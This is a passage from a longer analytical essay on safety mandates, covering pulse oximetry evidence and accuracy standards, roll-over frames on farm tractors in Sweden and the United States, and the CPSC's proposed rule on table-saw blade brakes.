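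Moller and colleagues (1993) ran a much more rigorous test, though of pulse oximetry alone. They randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to have an oximeter or not, during the operation and in the recovery room. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the oximeter group and gave those patients more supplementary oxygen. During the operation, 12 patients with an oximeter and 26 without showed signs that the heart muscle was short of blood. But the oximeter group did not do better overall. Complications followed in 10 per cent of that group and 9.4 per cent of the other, a difference that chance could explain, and the same number of patients in each group died in hospital.

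Evidence from malpractice claims is mixed. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anaesthetists reviewed 1,175 closed claims and judged whether extra monitors could have prevented the injury. Of the mishaps they considered preventable with extra monitors, they thought oximetry and capnography together could have prevented 93 per cent. Like Volpe's analysis of air crashes, this method assumes that people would have responded correctly to the warning. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended. Cheney and others (2006) found that the share of closed claims involving death or brain damage fell over time, but the decline did not coincide with the arrival of the new monitors. This counts against the monitors, though not decisively, because the share also depends on how many claims patients bring for minor injuries, and claims do not show how many operations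 went well.

### Why rare accidents defeat a trial

Moller's trial was very large by medical standards, but far too small to show whether oximetry prevents disasters. Eichhorn reported 11 accidents in a million operations, or roughly one in 90,000. Each half of the trial had about 10,400 patients, so at that rate we would expect about 0.1 such accidents in the half without oximeters. There was therefore about a 90 per cent chance that this half would contain no accident for an oximeter to prevent.

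Even if oximeters prevented every such accident, a trial would need at least six accidents, all in the group without oximeters, for a statistically significant result. If the device did nothing, each accident would be equally likely to fall in either group, so five accidents would all fall in the same group one time in 16, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Six would all fall in the same group one time in 32. To have an 80 per cent chance of seeing six or more accidents, researchers would need enough patients in the group without oximeters to expect about eight. That means about 800,000 patients in each group, or 1.6 million in all, about 77 times as many as Moller had.

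A device that prevented only half of the accidents would need a much larger trial. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the accident rate without the device and p₂ the rate with it. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent threshold, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With rates of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, n comes to about 4.7 million, so the trial would need more than nine million patients.

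The problem applies only to rare accidents. By the same formula, Moller's trial could probably have detected a fall in ordinary complications from 10 per cent to just under 9, but it did not find one. In a summary of the evidence, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, also considered the available trials large enough to show a reduction in complications. It added that all of them took place in developed countries with high standards of care, and that oximetry might do more good elsewhere. Oximetry therefore probably does little to reduce common complications in well-staffed hospitals. Its effect on the rare disasters that prompted the rules has not been measured.

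### The defenders' reply

Eichhorn (2020) writes that by the late 1980s supporters of the monitoring standards had recognised that a trial of them would need enormous numbers of patients. They also thought it unethical to leave a comparison group unmonitored, and did not believe patients would agree to it. In Moller's Danish trial, researchers were able to withhold an oximeter, but Eichhorn was referring to the whole set of measures, including the anaesthetist's constant attention. Harvard's 1985 rules did not require oximetry, so the Danish trial did not test them.

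Eichhorn relies mainly on the price of insurance instead of a trial. Malpractice premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists fell by 33 per cent in 1989 alone and by 66 per cent between 1986 and 1991. He argues that insurers would not have cut premiums unless accidents had become fewer and less severe. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on the judgement of anyone who wrote the standards, and an insurer that misread the trend would lose money. But premiums cannot show why claims fell, and Islam and Auerbach note that some researchers give as much credit to better training and safer drugs as to the standards.

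The case for the standards therefore rests mostly on how the accidents happen. A disconnected hose deprives a patient of oxygen, an alarm reveals the disconnection, and an anaesthetist in the room can reconnect it. The measures were also fairly cheap once a hospital owned the equipment, and the devices posed little direct risk. Frequent alarms may, however, distract staff or teach them to ignore warnings. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of an intensive care unit in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes on average and 72 per cent of alarms led to no change in treatment. On balance, the hospitals' decision to act before there was proof was reasonable, even though the size of the benefit is unknown.

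It may now be too late to test the effect of standard monitoring. Islam and Auerbach expected that future studies would be unable to include a group without it, because it had become part of normal care. The ASA's committee now bases its recommendations on exhaustive literature searches and statistical reviews, but in 1986 there was almost no such evidence to review. Eichhorn thinks it highly unlikely that the society will issue new detailed standards like those of 1986.

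### How accurate an oximeter has to be

The ASA told anaesthetists to use an oximeter but did not specify how accurate it had to be, which was a matter for a technical standard. ISO published its first standard for pulse oximeters, ISO 9919, in 1992, three years after the ASA made the device compulsory. ISO (2011) published the first edition of the current standard, ISO 80601-2-61.

To measure accuracy, a laboratory lowers the oxygen in healthy volunteers' blood under controlled conditions. It then compares each oximeter reading with a measurement from a sample of arterial blood taken at the same time. The standard summarises the errors in a single figure, the accuracy root mean square:

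A_rms = √[Σ(oximeter reading − blood sample)² ÷ number of pairs]

An oximeter passes if its combined error across all the volunteers is low enough, so a device can pass even if it is much less accurate for a small group of them. Suppose the typical error is 2 percentage points for nine volunteers out of ten and 4 points for the tenth. The combined figure is √(0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 16), or about 2.3 points, which is barely worse than if everyone had an error of 2.

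### Less accurate readings on darker skin

Skin pigment affects the light that an oximeter measures. By 2005, 16 years after the ASA's requirement, researchers had published laboratory evidence that accuracy differed between people with light and dark skin, especially at low oxygen levels. The error matters most when the reading is too high, because the patient may be short of oxygen while the screen shows a safe figure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, did not issue a public warning until February 2021.

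The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) reports that in 2022 a panel of outside advisers concluded that prescription oximeters performed differently on patients with dark skin, putting them at greater risk. The panel also suspected other causes, such as poor blood flow, and wanted the limit on A_rms lowered and a standard way of assessing skin colour. The FDA published a discussion paper in 2023, consulted a second panel in February 2024 and issued the draft in January 2025.

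The draft recommends testing each new oximeter on at least 150 healthy volunteers with a wide range of skin tones. Researchers would grade skin colour on the forehead with the ten-level Monk Skin Tone scale, and the manufacturer would show that the device works comparably well across the levels. The agency also wants manufacturers to retest models already on the market and submit the results, according to MedTech Dive, and plans to list online the oximeters labelled as performing equally well on all skin tones. The recommendations would not be binding even in a final guidance, and a manufacturer could use another method that satisfied the law.

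The guidance was still a draft at the start of October 2026. The FDA had included the topic in its plans for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit.

ISO finished first, publishing *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the third edition of its oximeter standard, in April. It requires more volunteers than the 2017 edition and a more even spread of skin tones among them, and it lowers the maximum A_rms. Manufacturers must also determine the differential bias, a measure of how far a device's average error varies with a factor such as skin pigmentation. This addresses the weakness of a single combined figure. The FDA's draft still refers to the 2017 edition for its test method, so the agency will probably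 have to revise that part before issuing a final version.

Manufacturers can also act before the guidance is final. Medtronic has obtained FDA clearance for an oximeter with a new processor, which the company says is designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Buyers will be able to compare the oximeter with rival products only when several manufacturers publish results from the same test.

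Some consumer devices may escape these requirements. In January 2026 the FDA updated its policy on "general wellness" products, which it does not regulate as medical devices. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that a wearable that estimates oxygen saturation may now qualify if it presents the figure in connection with sleep, activity or similar matters and the manufacturer has validated it. The FDA has not made clear what validation it expects.

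## Roll-over frames on farm tractors

American farmers took decades to accept a steel frame that keeps an overturning tractor from crushing its driver, whereas American anaesthetists adopted basic monitoring rules within a few years of the Harvard hospitals. The case for the frame was easier to make, because overturns were common and often fatal, the frame was simple, and American engineers published standards for it in 1967. Sweden had required frames on new tractors since 1959, so its record gives a rough idea of what an earlier mandate can achieve.

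Arndt (1971), in *Roll-Over Protective Structures for Farm and Construction Tractors*, estimated that overturning tractors had crushed 30,000 drivers in the previous 50 years. Engineers first tried to prevent overturns by making tractors more stable and teaching people to drive them better. A device introduced in 1939 cut the engine when the tractor began to tip, but it reacted too slowly to prevent the overturn.

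### How a tractor overturns

A tractor on a side slope tips over when its centre of gravity passes beyond the downhill wheels. In the simplest case, with the tractor standing still, this happens at an angle θ given by

tan θ = half the distance between the wheels ÷ height of the centre of gravity

A stationary tractor with wheels 1.6 metres apart and a centre of gravity 0.9 metres up tips sideways on a slope of about 42 degrees. A moving tractor can overturn on a much gentler slope if it turns too fast or a wheel drops into a ditch. It can also tip over backwards if the rear wheels are stuck or the load is too heavy, because the engine may lift the front of the tractor around the rear axle instead of driving it forward. According to *Preventing Death and Injury in Tractor Overturns with Roll-Over Protective Structures*, from the US public health agency CDC, most fatal overturns take less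 than a second, too little time for the driver to react.

Springfeldt, Thorson and Lee (1998), in *Sweden's Thirty-year Experience with Tractor Rollovers*, counted 488 overturns that injured or killed somebody between 1959 and 1978. About four in five were sideways, and 44 per cent of those were fatal, compared with 68 per cent of backward overturns.

A roll-over frame often stops an overturning tractor from rolling further, though it does not prevent the overturn. Its posts rise above the seat and hold the weight of the machine off the driver. A seat belt keeps the driver inside the space that the frame protects. A driver thrown out of that space can die under the tractor or the frame. Penn State Extension's *Rollover Protection for Farm Tractor Operators* gives an estimate that a frame and seat belt together are 99 per cent effective in preventing death or serious injury. The frame absorbs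 the energy of the impact by bending, so the owner must replace it after a single overturn.

### Sweden requires a frame

Some farmers had welded home-made cages to their tractors since the 1920s, but most farmers did not want them. *Danger In The Fields*, Gehlhausen's guide for lawyers suing tractor manufacturers, reports that Sweden's testing institute for farm machinery began work on frames in 1954. By 1959 the institute had two strength tests, one using a swinging weight and the other a crushing load. Sweden could therefore test frames before it required them, whereas the FAA made terrain warnings compulsory in 1974 without a technical standard.

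Swedish farmers rarely bought frames as an option, and only about 6 per cent of tractors had one in the late 1950s. From 1 July 1959 the National Board of Safety and Health required a frame on every new tractor. From 1965 every tractor driven by an employee had to have one, whatever its age. The board required crush-resistant cabs on new tractors from 1970 and extended this requirement to all tractors in the early 1980s. Farmers strongly opposed the rules and received no compensation for the cost, but inspectors enforced them.

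The frames appear to have worked from the start. Gehlhausen reports 40 known overturns of Swedish tractors with frames between 1959 and 1966. Only one driver died, and he had tried to jump clear.

### From highway mowers to Deere's frame

In the United States, three engineers at the University of California, Davis, built and tested a frame in 1956. The first large user was North Dakota's highway department. Invention & Technology recounts that its safety coordinator, Warren Hanson, had frames fitted to seven tractor mowers in 1959 and to all 190 by the following year. Hanson had seen light canopies on logging tractors during a holiday in Montana. He let each of the department's seven districts design its own frame from whatever materials it had, for about $40 a frame. According to Gehlhausen, no overturn killed or permanently injured a department employee from then until at least 1966.

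The department owned the tractors and employed the drivers, so it could equip the whole fleet without persuading anyone to buy a frame, whereas tractor manufacturers had to sell theirs to farmers. In December 1962 a symposium at the winter meeting of the American Society of Agricultural Engineers (ASAE) recommended that manufacturers adopt frames immediately, but most were slow to do so. Oliver had built two prototypes in 1960 but dropped them after its dealers predicted that they would not sell. Deere & Company had built a frame in 1959 but set it aside for four years because its engineers were busy with new tractor models.

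Deere announced its frame, the Roll-Gard, on 4 June 1966 and sold it with a seat belt. It had only two posts, which left room for front loaders, cultivators and other implements. Deere patented the frame in 1969, according to a notice on the machinery site MachineFinder about an exhibition at Deere's museum. The company later gave its patent rights and engineering data to the public. A Deere report quoted by the motoring site MotorBiscuit dates the free use of the patents to 1971.

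The patent gift therefore cannot explain the 1967 standards, though Deere may have shared its engineering data earlier. From 1971, the gift let competitors copy the two-post frame without paying. By contrast, patents became a major issue in the later dispute over blade brakes for table saws.

### What the standards tested

ASAE's standards of 1967 came in two parts. One dealt with whether tractors should have frames and the other with how strong a frame had to be. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) also published standards, and OSHA based its own regulations on an SAE text of 1970. OSHA's *Roll-Over Protective Structures* (2005) sets out the tests in detail. They were of three kinds:

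- **Static load.** A machine pushes slowly against the top of the frame while instruments record the force and how far the frame bends. The frame has to absorb a set amount of energy without bending into the driver's space.
- **Impact.** A heavy pendulum strikes the frame from behind and from the side. Penn State Extension gives its weight as 4,410 pounds, or two tonnes.
- **Field upset.** Testers overturn a real tractor. For the sideways test it drives at 10 miles an hour, or its top speed if lower, up a ramp 18 inches high at the edge of a bank. For the backward test it climbs a slope of at least 63 degrees until it falls over.

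The energy absorbed in the static test is the area under the curve of force against bending:

energy absorbed = ∫ force d(distance bent)

A strong frame can therefore fail if it is too stiff, because it bends too little. Researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, found this when they built a frame from composite material instead of steel. McKenzie, Ronaghi and colleagues report in *Implementing and Developing Industry Standards in the Design of Agricultural Safety Systems* that the frame withstood nearly twice the tractor's weight but did not bend enough to absorb the required energy. They concluded that it would have to qualify through the impact test instead.

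The formal standards mainly specified performance, although OSHA's also required frames to generally resemble a drawing. They allowed Deere's two-post design but did not require it, so manufacturers could also sell four-post frames and reinforced cabs. According to Gehlhausen, Deere had developed its frame with the Swedish pendulum test, while ASAE's 1967 standards relied mainly on static loads. Two-post frames still became the most common type, and Deere's design was a de facto standard.

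### Eighteen years as an optional extra

Gehlhausen says that the manufacturers' own trade association wrote the first ASAE standard, which stated that tractors "shall" have roll-over frames. ASAE made frames optional in 1972 and did not require them again until 1985. Gehlhausen's account is partisan, because he wanted to show juries that manufacturers had ignored their own standard. But Penn State Extension confirms that manufacturers sold frames as optional equipment on most models between 1967 and 1985 and that few farmers bought them.

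Roll-over frames first retailed for between $105 and $200, and many farmers trusted their own driving. They had little reason to think a frame essential when manufacturers offered tractors without one. By 1986, only about a third of American tractors had a frame.

Karlson and Noren (1979) found in *Farm tractor fatalities* that the death rate from tractor accidents on Wisconsin farms rose from 10.9 per 100,000 male residents in 1961–65 to 13.6 in 1971–75. They concluded that voluntary standards had failed. The figures include accidents other than overturns, and tractor use may have changed, but they are good evidence that selling roll-over frames as an option had not reduced deaths overall.

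The frames themselves worked. A Colorado State University guide in the farm safety database NASD reports 175 overturns in Nebraska between January 1966 and January 1972. Of the 167 overturns without a frame, 78 were fatal, compared with none of the eight with a frame. If frames had made no difference, the chance of no deaths in those eight would have been less than one in a hundred. The sample is small and farmers probably left many harmless overturns unreported, but the result fits the Swedish experience.

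OSHA required farm employers to provide a roll-over frame and seat belt on any tractor of more than 20 horsepower made after 25 October 1976, if an employee drove it. It exempted low tractors used in orchards and farm buildings where a frame would not fit, and tractors carrying equipment, such as corn pickers, that could not work with a frame. Because the rule applied to employers, not manufacturers, a farmer who worked alone or with family could still buy a new tractor without a frame.

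Most farms with employees also escaped enforcement. Congress funds OSHA on the condition that it spend none of the money on enforcement at most farms, although NASD's *Tractor Risk Abatement and Control* notes that the employer's legal duty remains. According to CDC, OSHA's rule has never been enforced on farms with fewer than 11 employees except in California, Oregon and Washington, and it covers about 8 per cent of American farms.

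A voluntary agreement reached far more buyers than the mandate because it applied to the few companies that made tractors instead of the many people who bought them. In 1984 two farm safety bodies asked the American Society of Agricultural Engineers (ASAE) to make roll-over frames standard equipment. ASAE adopted a voluntary standard for this in 1985, and all the major manufacturers agreed to follow it. Nearly all new farm tractors sold in the United States since 1986 have had a frame and seat belt. Sweden had passed a law requiring frames on new tractors in 1959.

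### The law falls behind the standard

OSHA's regulations did not keep up as the engineers revised their tests. SAE replaced its early standards in 1977 with a new one, which OSHA agreed to treat as equivalent. By 1991 SAE and ASAE had both moved to newer tests compatible with ISO's. Deere wrote to ask OSHA to accept frames that met these tests instead of OSHA's own.

OSHA (1991) agreed that the newer standards gave better protection. Three large manufacturers had supplied test results, and in every case a frame that could pass the old test failed the new one until the manufacturer strengthened the rear considerably. The legal minimum was therefore well below what engineers now thought prudent, although this does not mean that the older frames were collapsing in real overturns. OSHA's letter allowed manufacturers to meet the newer standards but could not oblige them to. The agency said it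 would use this interpretation until it could change its regulations.

In 1996, as part of an effort to simplify its rules, OSHA replaced its detailed tests with references to SAE and ASAE standards. It cited editions from 1970 and 1974 rather than the ones it had called superior five years earlier. Saying that the requirements were unchanged, OSHA did not invite comments.

Several years later OSHA learned that the texts differed after all. Its original rule for construction tractors had accepted either a laboratory test or a field upset, while the SAE standard required both. The OSHA rule also let manufacturers check small steel samples for brittleness in the cold, while the SAE standard required a test of the whole frame at 0°F (−18°C). The rules for farm tractors had similar differences.

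In December 2005 OSHA moved to restore its original tests because it had replaced them in 1996 without giving the public a chance to comment on the differences. The change would take effect the following February unless someone raised a significant objection. OSHA would consider only objections to the legality of the 1996 procedure or to minor changes of wording, so the process could not introduce the stronger tests. The agency was restoring requirements it had already judged inferior, fourteen years after Deere's letter. This may have mattered little in practice, since manufacturers could follow the newer standards and had asked to do so, but anyone who read only the regulations would have had an outdated idea of a good frame.

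### The tractors already in use

The 1985 agreement did not cover tractors already on farms, and tractors in the United States often last 30 to 40 years or more. CDC reports that 38 per cent of American tractors had frames in 1993 and 51 per cent in 2004, an increase of 1.2 percentage points a year. A later survey found that 59 per cent had them in 2006. At the 1993–2004 pace, the share would have reached 100 per cent in about 2040.

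Between 1992 and 2005, tractor overturns killed 1,412 workers on American farms, or about 101 a year. The death rate did not fall significantly over that time, even though almost every new tractor had a roll-over frame. NIOSH has estimated that equipping every tractor with a frame would reduce the rate by at least 71 per cent.

Owners can add a frame to many older tractors, but price is only part of the reason some don't. In one survey of New York farmers, 12 per cent were willing to pay $400 for a frame, and 40 per cent said they would never accept one even if it were free. In a later New York survey, 20 per cent refused a frame even when offered the full cost. Farmers said a frame would not fit through low doorways or under trees, they knew how to control a tractor, or having one installed was too much trouble.

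Farmers without frames were often those least able to replace a tractor. On farms with sales below $10,000, 40 per cent of tractors had a frame, compared with 67 per cent on farms with sales of $100,000 or more. Browning (1999) estimated that 55.6 per cent of Kentucky farms with at least one tractor had no tractor with a frame.

Manufacturers had some legal reason to contact these owners. In *Romero v. Navistar* (1992), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that a manufacturer must use reasonable care to warn users of dangers it learns about after the sale. But Gehlhausen concedes that manufacturers had won most of the reported overturn trials. He also complains that most manufacturers had stopped making frames for their older models while still selling the parts that kept those tractors running.

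Frames are also not always in place. Some owners removed theirs because it blocked their view or would not fit in a building. Folding frames fit in low buildings, but the driver has to raise them again afterwards. To remove that step, NIOSH began work in 1995 on a frame that stays lowered until a sensor detects an overturn. The prototype passed the existing static and field tests, but those tests did not cover how reliably such a frame should deploy. McKenzie and colleagues report that the search for commercial partners showed the need for a standard on this point. NIOSH researchers and a contractor wrote most of a draft, and the engineers' society planned to vote on it in autumn 2007. North Dakota had equipped its mowers without waiting for a standard, but it was building simple steel frames for its own drivers. A company selling a frame that has to deploy in a fraction of a second faces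 a much greater risk if it fails.

### What the Swedish figures can show

The number of tractors in Sweden roughly doubled between the late 1950s and the late 1980s, while deaths from overturns fell from 25 a year to less than one. The first three columns below come from Springfeldt and colleagues. The last shows the calculated death rate if frames had been the only change. The calculation assumes that a frame prevents every death and that tractors without one remained as dangerous, and as heavily used, as in 1957–60.

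| Period | Tractors with frames | Deaths per 100,000 tractors | Expected from frames alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–60 | 6% | 15 | 15 |
| 1966–70 | 49% | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| 1971–75 | 68% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 1976–80 | 80% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1986–90 | 93% | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The actual rate fell faster than even perfect frames would explain on these assumptions, so something else must have helped. Newer tractors had a lower centre of gravity, and drivers may have had better training. Farmers also kept more old tractors in reserve. By the late 1980s about 40 per cent of Swedish tractors were reserve machines, which ran for an estimated 100 hours a year, against 500 for a main tractor. If most tractors without frames were in this group, their drivers were at risk for far fewer hours. Thelin's *Rollover Fatalities* likewise attributes the fall in deaths across northern Europe to information and education as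 well as to legislation.

The Swedish data are most reliable for deaths, because employers and farmers reported all of them but only about two-thirds of injuries that led to sick leave. Deaths fell from 20 a year in 1961–65 to nine in 1966–70, just after Sweden extended the frame requirement to older tractors driven by employees. The timing also suggests that the rules reduced deaths, though frames were spreading through sales of new tractors at the same time.

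The trends within Sweden and the United States are more informative than a direct comparison of their death rates. The share of Swedish tractors with frames rose by 43 percentage points in about ten years, and the death rate fell by three-quarters. The American share rose by 13 points in 11 years, and the death rate barely changed. NIOSH estimates that American farms have 4.8 million tractors, so about 100 deaths a year is roughly two per 100,000 tractors. Sweden's rate was higher than that when half its tractors had frames, perhaps because of differences in terrain, tractor use or the way each country counted deaths.

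The Swedish rule for new tractors would have worked more slowly in the United States. Swedish tractors stayed in active use for about 15 to 20 years. In the New York study, a third of tractors were more than 20 years old. Almost none of these older tractors had frames, and farmers were only slightly less likely to use them for their main fieldwork than newer ones.

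## Blade brakes on table saws

Since 2004 an American company, SawStop, has sold table saws with a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. Most other manufacturers adopted better guards instead, and neither the industry's voluntary standard nor federal law requires the brake. SawStop enforced its patents, unlike Deere, which gave away the patents on its tractor frame. Opponents of a mandate made SawStop's patents one of their main arguments.

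A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. The user pushes the wood into the blade by hand, and a slip, a distraction or a sudden movement of the wood can bring the hand into contact with it. The fullest account of the dispute is the CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the last of its proposed rules. The agency estimated that Americans had about 8.2 million table saws in 2017. Nearly four in five table saws sold are bench saws, which are small and portable and start at $129.

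### How the brake works

The saw puts a small voltage on the blade. When a hand touches the blade, the electrical signal changes and the saw jams a block of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops in less than five milliseconds, and its momentum carries it down below the table. The user usually gets a small cut.

The depth of the cut depends mainly on how fast the hand is moving:

depth of cut ≈ speed of the hand × time until the blade stops or drops away

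The CPSC proposed limiting cuts to a depth of 3.5 mm when a hand approaches the blade at one metre per second. At that speed, a hand moves one millimetre every millisecond, so a saw would have about 3.5 milliseconds to react. Researchers at UL had found that cuts deeper than 4 mm tend to need more than simple treatment. The CPSC subtracted half a millimetre because its artificial finger had no outer layer of skin. In 11 tests, a SawStop saw cut the artificial finger 1.5 to 2.8 mm deep.

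The Power Tool Institute (PTI), the manufacturers' trade group, wanted tests at higher speeds as well, because faster contact causes worse injuries. The CPSC replied that a hand was unlikely to move faster than 0.37 metres per second, but it took this figure from a submission by SawStop's inventor. It acknowledged that above one metre per second the brake might not prevent a serious injury.

Each time the brake fires, it uses up a $95 cartridge and usually ruins a blade costing $30 to $90. SawStop estimated from its cartridge sales that this happens about once in nine years of use. Taking into account that blades wear out anyway, the CPSC put the average cost at $14 a year.

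Some of these stops are false alarms, because wet wood and aluminium conduct electricity and can set off the brake. The saw therefore has a bypass mode, which switches off at the next start. Based on the CPSC's figures, false stops could be common. Table saws overall cause about one medically treated blade injury for every 167 years of use, so the brake fires roughly 18 times as often as people on ordinary saws need treatment. Minor cuts that nobody would have reported must account for some of the difference, and SawStop's customers may use their saws more than most.

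### From licence offers to a petition

Adler (2017), a commissioner who supported the rule, recounts the early history in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard*. Steve Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, built a prototype in 1999 and tested it on hot dogs, then on his own finger. He and two colleagues spent several years offering licences to saw manufacturers, without success.

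In April 2003 SawStop's founders petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to require every table saw to limit the depth of a cut to an eighth of an inch when a hand approached at one foot per second. They promised to charge no more than 8 per cent of a saw's wholesale price for a licence. In November 2004 they began selling their own saws.

The manufacturers may have refused because they feared lawsuits. In a statement attached to the CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), Commissioner Richard Trumka suggested that a company selling one saw with a brake would have trouble defending its other saws in court. He gave no direct evidence, but UL officials had told Cheit much the same about improving their chimney standard.

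Bosch, Hitachi, Stanley Black & Decker and Techtronic Industries did form a joint venture through PTI to develop their own versions of the technology. According to Trumka, CPSC staff credited the venture with at least one saleable product. This was probably Bosch's REAXX saw, which used an explosive charge to drop the blade below the table.

### Better guards instead

The voluntary standard for table saws was UL 987, which UL first published in 1971. Its 2007 edition required a riving knife and a modular guard from January 2010. A riving knife is a curved plate behind the blade that stops the cut from closing on the blade and throwing the wood back. A modular guard covers the blade with separate barriers at the top and sides.

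The CPSC opened a formal rulemaking in October 2011 by asking the public whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. Meanwhile, UL spent almost five years developing a performance test for blade brakes. In 2015 and 2016 it held ballots on adding a brake requirement to its standards, which would have limited the depth of a cut to 4 mm at an approach speed of one metre per second. The CPSC's staff wrote in support, but both ballots failed. According to Adler, industry representatives voted overwhelmingly against the requirement.

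In 2017 UL published the test on its own as a recommended practice. Anyone could now measure how well a brake worked, but no standard required a saw to have one. The CPSC proposed a rule that May after a 3–2 vote, and a revised version in November 2023 after a 3–1 vote. Both versions would have set a performance standard and given manufacturers three years to comply.

### Whether the new guards reduced injuries

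The CPSC's national estimates, based on a sample of emergency departments, showed no statistically significant trend in blade injuries between 2010 and 2021, although by then most saws in use had the new guards.

| Year | Blade injuries treated in emergency departments | Per 10,000 saws in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30,100 | 34.7 |
| 2015 | 30,800 | 37.2 |
| 2018 | 31,300 | 37.8 |
| 2021 | 30,000 | 29.9 |

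Amputations and hospital admissions showed no significant trend either. The agency concluded that the guards had not been effective.

Its own special study of injuries in 2017, however, had found the risk of injury about seven times as high on saws that did not meet the revised standard as on those that did. If the guards alone were responsible, equipping half of all saws with them would have cut the injury rate by about 43 per cent, and the national figures show no drop close to that size. The study covered only one year, and investigators could not identify the type of guard in a fifth of the injuries. People who had bought newer saws may also have been more careful.

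The national figures cannot rule out a smaller benefit, because each year's estimate has a margin of error of about 20 per cent and the CPSC did not adjust for changes in how much people used their saws.

A guard also protects users only while it is on the saw, and some cuts require taking it off. Investigators in the 2017 study found the guard off in 22 of 25 injuries on saws with the new type and in 91 of 102 injuries on saws with the old type. This suggests that users remove both types. But these numbers can't show how well either type protects users who leave it on without data on how often uninjured users remove it.

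### Counting the cost of a lost finger

The special study estimated that emergency departments treated about 26,500 blade injuries in 2017, including 2,800 amputations. The CPSC used a statistical model to add 22,675 injuries treated elsewhere, for a total of 49,176. The agency estimated that these injuries cost $3.97 billion a year. Medical bills and lost work made up 31 per cent, and the rest was pain and suffering, which the agency estimated from jury awards in product liability cases. Amputations accounted for about 9 per cent of the injuries but 55 per cent of the cost.

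For bench saws, this came to $411 per saw per year. The agency converted this into a value over the saw's lifetime of n years, discounting future costs at 3 per cent a year:

lifetime cost = annual cost × (1 − 1.03⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.03

Over a ten-year lifetime, injuries cost about $3,500 per bench saw. The CPSC assumed that a brake would prevent 90 per cent of that cost. SawStop had reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury, but some people cut themselves on a stationary blade or with the brake switched off.

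| Type of saw | Injury costs prevented per saw | Added cost per saw |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | $3,153 | $338–$1,210 |
| Contractor (larger, for building work) | $5,175 | $531–$1,376 |
| Cabinet (heaviest) | $11,579 | $576–$1,276 |

The added cost includes manufacturing, replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw. It excludes licence fees, which the agency treated as a transfer between companies. For bench saws, the lower figure uses SawStop's forecast of the price increase and the higher one uses PTI's, so the benefits exceed the costs even on the manufacturers' estimate.

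The CPSC estimated the total net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. However, it seems to have subtracted the costs from the total cost of injuries instead of from the 90 per cent it expected to prevent. Correcting this gives a net benefit of about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, so the benefits still exceed the costs.

How pain is valued matters more. If only medical bills and lost work counted, the benefit for a bench saw would be roughly $980, which is between the low and high estimates of the cost. Giving no value to the pain of losing a finger would be hard to justify, but the case for putting brakes on the cheapest saws depends on the jury awards.

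### The argument over price and choice

The CPSC expected the cheapest bench saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17 to 50 per cent. Opponents argued that people who could not afford a new saw would keep an old one or make the same cuts with a more dangerous tool. The agency agreed that this would reduce the benefits. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, warned that most or all small manufacturers would leave the market.

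Many woodworkers also objected on principle. Only about 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal supported regulation. Some opponents owned a SawStop but wanted others to remain free to decide whether the brake was worth the money.

Adler replied that users know a blade can cut them but not how likely this is, and that other people pay roughly $1 billion a year of the cost of injuries through insurance and taxes. He described Josh Ward, a high school student who was helping his woodwork teacher when the saw caught a board and pulled in his hand. Ward was by all accounts following his training, but he permanently lost two fingers and half the function of the others. His case also weakens the free-choice argument, since a student presumably has no say in which saw a school buys.

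Supporters mainly argued that a remedy was already on sale while the injuries continued. Consumer Reports (2024) noted that table saw injuries sent an average of 87 people a day for emergency treatment.

### Patents and a conditional pledge

Either proposed rule would have allowed any design that passed the test, but manufacturers also had to avoid infringing SawStop's patents. Bosch's saw passed the CPSC's depth test and was cheaper to reset than SawStop's, because activation did not destroy the blade and each $100 cartridge worked twice. SawStop filed a complaint in 2015, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission banned Bosch from importing and selling the saw because it infringed two patents. By 2023 the only other brake on the American market was an option on a Felder Group saw that cost more than $25,000.

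Commissioner Peter Feldman voted against the CPSC's 2023 proposal because it risked giving a monopoly to SawStop, the company that had petitioned for the rule. SawStop had more than 100 related patents, and he said the agency did not know the status of most of them or the terms on which other companies could license them.

Adler thought SawStop's original promise of an 8 per cent fee was enough. The fee would add an estimated $37 to $57 to a typical bench saw, and SawStop had also promised to license any manufacturer once a rule was in place. A competitor's lawyers wanted SawStop to commit to "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms, as patent holders often do when they help write a voluntary standard. Adler answered that the CPSC had no power to require such a commitment and that negotiating the terms could take years.

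In February 2024, SawStop (2024) pledged to dedicate one patent to the public on the day a rule took effect. The company said opponents had called this patent their main obstacle. But according to Commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024), SawStop's chief executive declined at a hearing to commit to licensing the company's other patents. That May, SawStop sued Felder over three of them. The two commissioners took this as proof that SawStop intended to control who could sell a saw with a brake. No rule took effect, so the pledge never applied.

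### A voluntary standard as a reason not to regulate

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, if an industry has adopted and implemented its own standard for a risk, the CPSC can impose a mandatory standard for that risk only after finding that the industry's standard is unlikely to reduce it adequately or that manufacturers are unlikely to comply.

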